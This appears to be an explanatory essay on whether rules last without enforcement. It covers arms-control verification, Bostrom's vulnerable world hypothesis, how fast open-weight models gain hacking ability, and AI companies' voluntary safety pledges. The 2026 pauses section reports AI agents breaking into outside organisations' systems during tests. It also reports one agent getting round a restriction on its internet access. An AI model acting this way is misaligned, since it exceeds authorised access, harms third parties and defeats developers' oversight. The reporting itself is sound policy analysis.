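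The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade ban turned a prisoner's dilemma into something more like an assurance game. When few countries belong, a country loses little by staying out. Once most of its trading partners have joined, staying out costs it more than complying. Members barely had to use the penalty, because every country eventually joined. The fund helped poor countries that were willing to comply. When Russia and several of its neighbours missed their deadlines in the 1990s, they received aid on condition that they kept to a new timetable. Members have cut their use of the controlled chemicals by about 99 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

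Scientists, rather than the treaty's own reporting system, uncovered the biggest known breach of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. China faced no formal penalty, but it had little reason to damage its reputation to protect small firms, and cheaper substitutes were available. Exposing a violation seems to be enough to stop it when the government concerned has little interest in the banned product.

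### Why inspections can make a state less safe

In these cases, inspections worked best when they revealed little beyond what was in dispute. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the difficulty of limiting what inspections reveal is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. An agreement has to be transparent enough for one side to trust that the other isn't cheating, but secure enough that inspectors don't learn so much that their government would do better by attacking or arming. If the visits needed to detect cheating would also reveal which sites to bomb, there may be no deal that satisfies both conditions.

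Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds before the next check, and τ the chance that monitoring catches it if it has not. Let *S* be the benefit of having a deal at all, *G* what the cheat would gain from the new weapon compared with being caught and punished, and *k* the cost of the programme. If the whole benefit of the deal goes to the state that might arm, and future benefits count as much as present ones, that state will comply as long as

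[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, since the deal ends whether the monitors find the programme or the finished weapon appears, and the right side is its expected gain. With made-up values of 20 for *S*, 60 for *G* and 2 for *k*, the monitors need a much higher chance of detection as arming gets faster.

| Chance that a secret programme succeeds before the next check | Chance of detection needed |
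|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 71 per cent |

Now suppose that inspections good enough to catch 60 per cent of cheating would also reveal enough to make a surprise attack attractive. A deal is then possible in the first two rows but not in the third, even though both states would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger, some level of monitoring would always be good enough to support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

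In the 1920s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit air forces, because factories could switch from civil to military aircraft and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain resisted inspection partly because its own military stocks were low. Officials worried in one paper about revealing how little Britain had, and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

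Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's most painful example of how inspections can threaten the security of the state being inspected. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that guarded him. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The United States was also trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams, so he had good reason to think that giving inspectors full access might get him killed. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 invasion would not have happened if Iraq could have proved its compliance without putting him at risk. That is probably too strong, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found, but the American misreading of Iraq's obstruction is well documented.

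The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's compliance without full access to each other's weapons plants. It banned a class of missiles that were too small and mobile for satellites to follow reliably. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They settled for less access and a sensor at a Soviet plant that could detect whether a missile leaving it was banned, without revealing the design of permitted ones. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left, five years after first accusing Russia of a breach.

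The trade-off also helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. A neutral inspectorate could reduce such fears if both sides trusted it, though the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq has made that trust harder to build. In a later book, Vaynman adds that political upheaval inside a state can make agreements possible because rivals become unsure whether its old behaviour will continue.

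### Bombing the programme instead

A state that can neither get an agreement nor trust one may destroy the technology itself. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft wrecked Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) disputes the long-held view that the raid proved prevention works. Using Iraqi sources that became available after 2003, she found that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a weapon but had no organised weapons programme when Israel attacked. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs without being noticed. After the raid Saddam ordered a secret programme, based on uranium enrichment, that inspectors did not know about.

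Ten years later, as Coe and Vaynman note, Iraq was very close to having nuclear weapons. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections imposed after it ended the programme. Defenders of the raid can still say that Iraq had to start again by a harder route, and that it had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait. Bombing also does not always speed a programme up. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, although its government soon had a civil war to deal with, which was more urgent. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) argues that anyone choosing between such measures should consider the dangerous reactions they may provoke as well as their chance of success.

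Iran had the more advanced programme. In a 2015 deal, it accepted tight limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors had extensive access to its civilian nuclear sites but little to its military bases. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman think it may have been necessary for a deal, because inspections of the bases would have given the United States a list of targets. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the limits one by one. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

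Israel attacked that month, and the United States joined by bombing three nuclear sites. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at months. The director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years, and a Pentagon spokesman later estimated one to two. Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The strikes badly damaged buildings and centrifuges, and Israel killed a number of scientists, but a government that still has enriched uranium and people who know how to use it could work faster at a small hidden site than estimates for rebuilding the old plants suggest.

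Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and in early 2026 inspectors still could not verify where the enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026. They had other aims too, including Iran's missiles, but a second campaign so soon after the first casts doubt on the claim that the first had finished the job. Further bombing could not account for the uranium either, because burying a tunnel does not reveal how much is inside.

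The strikes on Iran may have weakened the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a European Leadership Network (2026) collection published in May, Oliver Meier writes about containing the damage that Israel's attacks did to non-proliferation, and Tarja Cronberg asks whether the treaty will survive the "militarisation" of non-proliferation. Other governments may now compare Iran, which was bombed while still in the treaty, with North Korea, which left and was not bombed. Supporters of the strikes can reply that governments will also notice that Iran was bombed for coming close to a nuclear weapon. It is too early to tell which lesson other governments will draw, and they may never disclose it.

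### Restraint without a penalty

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this but not all, because the United States also held back against enemies that could not have replied in kind. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald used records of American leaders' private discussions about Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War to argue that they came to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised state does not use. Some of her best evidence comes from people who disliked the norm. The minutes of a 1953 meeting show President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo, which suggests that it limited what they could do.

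In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the strength of Americans' aversion to using nuclear weapons. They asked participants to imagine that terrorists were building a nuclear bomb at a remote site, and to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on it. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In an experiment by Sagan and Valentino (2017), nearly 60 per cent approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to avoid the deaths of 20,000 American soldiers.

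These results suggest that public revulsion might not stop a president from using nuclear weapons. Most respondents seem to have avoided the weapons when they offered no advantage and to have reconsidered when they did. But survey respondents don't face the consequences of their choices, and Tannenwald's claim was mainly about officials, who have to think about allies, precedent and their place in history. The norm was also not the only restraint on American leaders, who usually had strong conventional forces to use instead and worried about what the Soviet Union or China might do. The taboo probably made leaders less willing to use nuclear weapons, but no one knows how much it would restrain them if using the weapons promised a decisive advantage.

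### Which features carry over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also instructive.

The dispute about order applies almost unchanged to AI. If the United States offered to limit AI only after China had opened its data centres, China would have the same objection that Stalin's diplomats had. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study Hatz reviews, warn that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable, and that the major powers do not yet share a comparable idea of what stability in AI would mean.

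Coe and Vaynman's trade-off probably applies to computing too, and may be more severe there. A large data centre can hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and military work, so an inspector sent to check one training run might learn much else. The 1987 missile sensor is the more promising precedent, and the technical question is whether anyone can build an equivalent for computing.

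Montreal's combination of trade restrictions and aid could also work for AI, as long as most countries need to buy something from the members. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling them roughly as the nuclear treaties control uranium and plutonium. The paper acknowledges a weakness in the comparison: better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, while the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb does not shrink every year. A limit on training runs would therefore have to keep falling to restrict the same level of ability, and governments would have to renegotiate each change or delegate it.

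Efforts to control AI lack other advantages that the earlier cases had. Scientists could detect CFC emissions by sampling the air in another country, but nobody can detect a training run that way. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and sell it throughout the economy, so a ban would cost far more than giving up germ weapons did. Zaidi and Dafoe add that people had seen what the bomb did to two cities before they tried to control it, whereas the harms of AI may not be visible in advance. They also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back. The superpowers could therefore tolerate limits even while they feared each other, but there is no obvious level of AI at which a government could decide that it had enough.

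## Does a more dangerous technology need more enforcement?

Nuclear treaties have been easier to enforce because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few organisations can produce either. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. He doubts that governments could have kept the method secret for long. He imagines extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious destroying many cities, and governments responding with police raids on homes, paid informers and on-the-spot executions for owning banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because law and order might instead collapse.

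### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

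The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom describes four ways such a world could be vulnerable.

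| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy destruction (Type-1)** | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| **Bad incentives for the powerful (Type-2a)** | A few powerful actors have reason to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
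| **Small harms that add up (Type-2b)** | Many people each gain by doing slight damage | Far worse global warming | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
| **Hidden danger (Type-0)** | Well-meaning people misjudge a risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

Bostrom then considers easier remedies. He says that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours avoiding particular lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and changing people's motives would not help much if destruction were easy. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take a thousand such people, ten or one.

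That leaves very effective policing within states and strong governance above them. Some technologies would require both. A state with a perfect police force could still attack its neighbours, and a worldwide ban on a home-made plague would fail if one state could not control its citizens.

Bostrom stops short of recommending this. He regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it gives a reason for more policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He deliberately says little about their drawbacks and gives no overall judgement. He suggests starting with modest measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own machines.

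The hypothesis would be true if the urn held even one black ball, so someone could accept it and still think AI needs no such policing. Whether AI needs it depends partly on how many people could use AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Why the number of actors matters

If each of *n* actors independently has a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the table, *p* is 0.1 per cent, so 99.9 per cent of actors cause no catastrophe in a typical year.

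| Number of actors | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Chance each actor can have if the yearly risk is to stay at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 |

So a standard of behaviour that is tolerable among ten actors is disastrous among a thousand. This is the best argument that norms and goodwill, which can restrain most people, are not enough for some technologies. But it depends on three assumptions.

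One assumption is that the actors succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 90 per cent chance that the attack is impossible for everyone, and a 10 per cent chance that it is possible and each actor has a 1 per cent chance of carrying it out in a given year. The average chance per actor is still 0.1 per cent, but the yearly risk from 1,000 actors is about 10 per cent instead of 63, because they all fail if the attack is impossible.

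The calculation also assumes that every actor has the same access and ability. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the necessary skill, the risk falls back to 1 per cent, and police who can identify those 10 do not need to watch the others.

Finally, the calculation leaves out defence. If vaccines or better software stopped 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed, 1,000 actors would pose a yearly risk of about 1 per cent. The risk would be the same if police intercepted 99 of every 100. The calculation shows how much protection is needed, but not whether it should come from enforcement.

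Having only a few actors does not guarantee safety either. Two governments that each have a 5 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe together pose about the same risk as the table's 100 actors, and watching ordinary citizens would not reduce the risk from those governments.

### How quickly AI capabilities spread

Few organisations can afford the compute needed to train the most advanced AI systems. But some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The companies cannot then withdraw these models or see how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards.

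*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how soon open models catch up with closed ones at hacking. It covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks on well-defended companies would be harder.

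Other measurements give somewhat different lags. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the lag separately for general ability and hacking. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen.

| Source | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
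|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models from April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

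The private tests suggest that developers of open models train them partly for the public tests, which would make the usual estimates of the lag too short. However, private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the gap in hacking was shrinking, while the LessWrong post found that the overall gap had grown since January 2025.

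A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the American leaders. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

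Suppose that ten developers have a dangerous capability at the start of a year and that an open release later gives it to 1,000 actors. If each has the 0.1 per cent yearly chance used above, the risk for that year is about 49 per cent with a lag of four months before the release and about 16 per cent with a lag of ten months. In the following year it is 63 per cent in both cases. Restricting the leading developers therefore gains time, and the lasting value of doing so depends on how others use that time.

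### Misuse by many or a race among few?

AI that can be used for hacking already seems widely available. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get round GLM-5.2's restrictions. But an ordinary cyberattack falls far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. He thinks a technology that lets five semi-skilled people build one small nuclear bomb in a year might also fall short, but one that lets them make a germ able to kill billions would clearly meet the threshold.

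Biology is therefore more worrying, but there is less evidence about how fast dangerous biological abilities spread. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, planning laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. But someone who wanted to start a pandemic would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities, so the lag of four to seven months it found there may not apply to biology.

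Building the most capable systems is a different problem. Bostrom suggests that a race to superintelligence may give the powerful bad incentives, because a cautious developer could lose its lead. Policing the public would not remove that pressure, and it might make conflict between states worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

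AI in 2026 resembles both cases, at different stages. A few developers race to create a capability, and within a year many people can use something close to it. Limits on the developers could slow both stages, but once a company has released a model's weights, only policing its users or defending against them can still help. Developers have taken some precautions when releasing models. Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while trusted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That delay is short compared with the months defenders may need.

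### What intensive policing could cost

Bostrom illustrates effective policing with a device that everyone would have to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send everything to AI systems, which would alert an officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output, though the cost may be the smallest of the difficulties.

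Even very accurate surveillance would accuse many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million wants to destroy a city, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that identifies 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would catch 7,920 plotters, miss 80, and accuse about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter caught. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To meet even that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

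A government could also use the system against its critics, or to control a population whose consent it no longer needed. Bostrom accepts that the system could help despots and discourage unusual opinions. He suggests designing it so that several independent groups must approve its use and each sees only the information it needs. This would make abuse harder as long as the groups stayed independent, but a government that wanted to abuse the system would have reason to replace them.

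The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. The most serious danger of such reliance is building something irreversible too early. Suppose a global enforcer prevents every catastrophe but has a 2 per cent chance each year of coming under a tyrant's permanent control. Over 50 years, the chance of permanent tyranny is about 64 per cent. That might be acceptable if the risk of catastrophe without the enforcer were 63 per cent every year. But at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of catastrophe over the same 50 years is about 39 per cent, so the world would be better off without the enforcer if the two outcomes are equally bad.

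Bostrom argues against waiting to build a surveillance system, because building one takes years and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. That would save time in an emergency, but it would also give a later government a nearly finished tool for tyranny. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. This is possible, but governments could also extend the careful project once a panic began.

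### Making attacks fail

A third approach is to make attacks do less damage, so that people don't have to trust potential attackers or watch everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called his version "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone much power over others, such as those that clean indoor air or make software more secure. Bostrom had earlier proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

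Researchers who study societal adaptation assume that AI capabilities will spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues look for ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. To deal with hackers who extort hospitals, a country might prosecute them, fix the hospitals' software and make sure hospitals keep backups of their records. Prosecution is a form of enforcement, but the other measures work even when nobody can find the hackers.

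Early access to a powerful model can help defenders a lot. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 after gaining access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

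But fixing a bug does not protect users until they install the fix, and attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit the bug. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, on its own, built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. A closed model's developer can restrict that use, but by October Epoch AI had found that the open model GLM-5.3 could also turn published fixes into working attacks. It did so for six Firefox releases before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Browsers usually update themselves quickly, but a hospital may take much longer to install a fix, and one critic told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

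Defenders could shorten this gap by sending out fixes faster and publishing details later. But for some technologies, defence may always cost far more than attack. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons, for example. Defence also does little to stop a developer from losing control of its own system. And it can make a race between states more dangerous if one side believes its defences would let it attack safely.

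Buterin does not rely entirely on defence. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Under one version, large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use each week. Governments would have to set up these controls before the emergency, and the countries that own most of the chips would have to agree to them.

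## Do AI companies keep promises that nobody enforces?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many safety promises, and for most of that time nobody could punish them for breaking one. If they kept those promises anyway, that would count against the claim that rules last only when someone has the power to enforce them.

### What companies did after promising

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House set no penalties and created no system to monitor compliance.

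Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 answers. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, the companies met the standard on 53 per cent of the questions. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

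| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100% |
| Mark AI-made sound and images (the eight companies whose models make them) | 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |
| Share risk information with the government | 13% |

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell something. A report on what a model can do also advertises the model. Protecting model weights costs money and attracts few customers, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. This fits the warning from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that good compliance may only mean that a promise required little.

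The scores could be too low, because Wang and colleagues treated a company's failure to disclose something as a failure to do it, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. They could also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for fairly small steps, even when a company was doing other things that undercut the promise. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without promising. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing practices. That would be the same selection bias that complicates research on treaties.

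At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had still not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. This failure is unusually clear because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

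The other twelve did publish, and the Seoul promise may have helped. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that companies announced over half of the known frameworks in 2025, after the summit. But when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they gave low scores, though they allow that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. Customers, staff and journalists can hardly punish a breach they cannot identify, so vague wording removes even the informal penalties that institutionalists rely on.

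### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. If the company could not put the safeguards in place quickly enough, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this pledge.

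The pledge had never been absolute. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic mainly argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that danger levels had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those results were not enough to show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory trials finished only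 after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger level would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade them. It also says that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards.

This is weaker evidence that competition destroys unilateral restraint than it first appears. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected the disadvantages of a pause to be too great, not because it had paused and fallen behind. That does suggest that nobody should have relied on the pledge. A company that mainly wanted to protect its revenue could make the same argument about safety research, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether its motive is safety or revenue.

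The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, but what it promises now depends on its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All its close rivals have strong safeguards | To match them, and to delay if necessary |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
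| A close rival has weak safeguards | No delay |

The first two promises cover only models that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. The policy is to hold back when others do, which is a sensible strategy in the assurance game. Its weakness is that if every developer adopted it, they might all hold back or all press ahead, without breaking a promise either way. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, which still had an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

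The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, although they disliked the change at first. They think a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a published report admitting to high risk will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy gave it a reason to deny that a model had become dangerous. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They add that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

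The old policy had some effect. Anthropic says it made the company develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025 and has kept. Eleven other companies have since published similar frameworks. So the promise seems to have worked while Anthropic could keep it on its own, and the company withdrew the part it thought it couldn't.

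### The pauses of summer 2026

Within six months, AI companies were pausing work anyway. During tests, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside organisations. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest danger level for hacking in its own safety framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and its *Path to Astra* records that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that this lasted several weeks.

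OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got round a restriction on its internet access, the company said it would pause the remaining training and testing of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

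No regulator ordered these pauses, so companies do sometimes hold back without being told to. But they were also under outside pressure. A model that breaks into strangers' computers is a faulty product and may expose its maker to lawsuits. The European Union could fine developers from 2 August. Axios and Reuters reported that a Senate inquiry and a Federal Trade Commission investigation were also under way in the United States by the end of September. Some staff were unhappy too, and one Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger of AI. The pauses came within weeks of the incidents, which suggests that the incidents themselves mattered most, but an incident also makes lawsuits, bad publicity and new laws more likely.

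The August pause in training did little to set OpenAI back. It lasted two weeks, little more than a tenth of the four-month average lead over open models that Epoch AI estimated, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. The September decisions were potentially much more damaging to the company, because it earns nothing from a model it does not sell and has trouble improving one it is not training. If OpenAI kept to them for months while its rivals carried on, it would be showing the kind of restraint that Anthropic said no company could promise in advance. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company itself decides when the pause ends.

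The incidents also gave the companies a more immediate reason to stop than many risks would, because a break-in has an identifiable victim who can blame the developer within days. A single company has much less reason to stop when a danger builds slowly and falls on everyone.

### What happens when a company breaks its word

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to control and monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported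 in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and creates no legal duties.

The signatories have since set themselves deadlines. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" for the board committees to meet by that date.

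Wang and colleagues had recommended that promises be precise and open to public checking, and the December deadlines are an improvement in that respect. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor but will find it harder to judge the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can choose an auditor that suits it, and its board decides what to do about the results.

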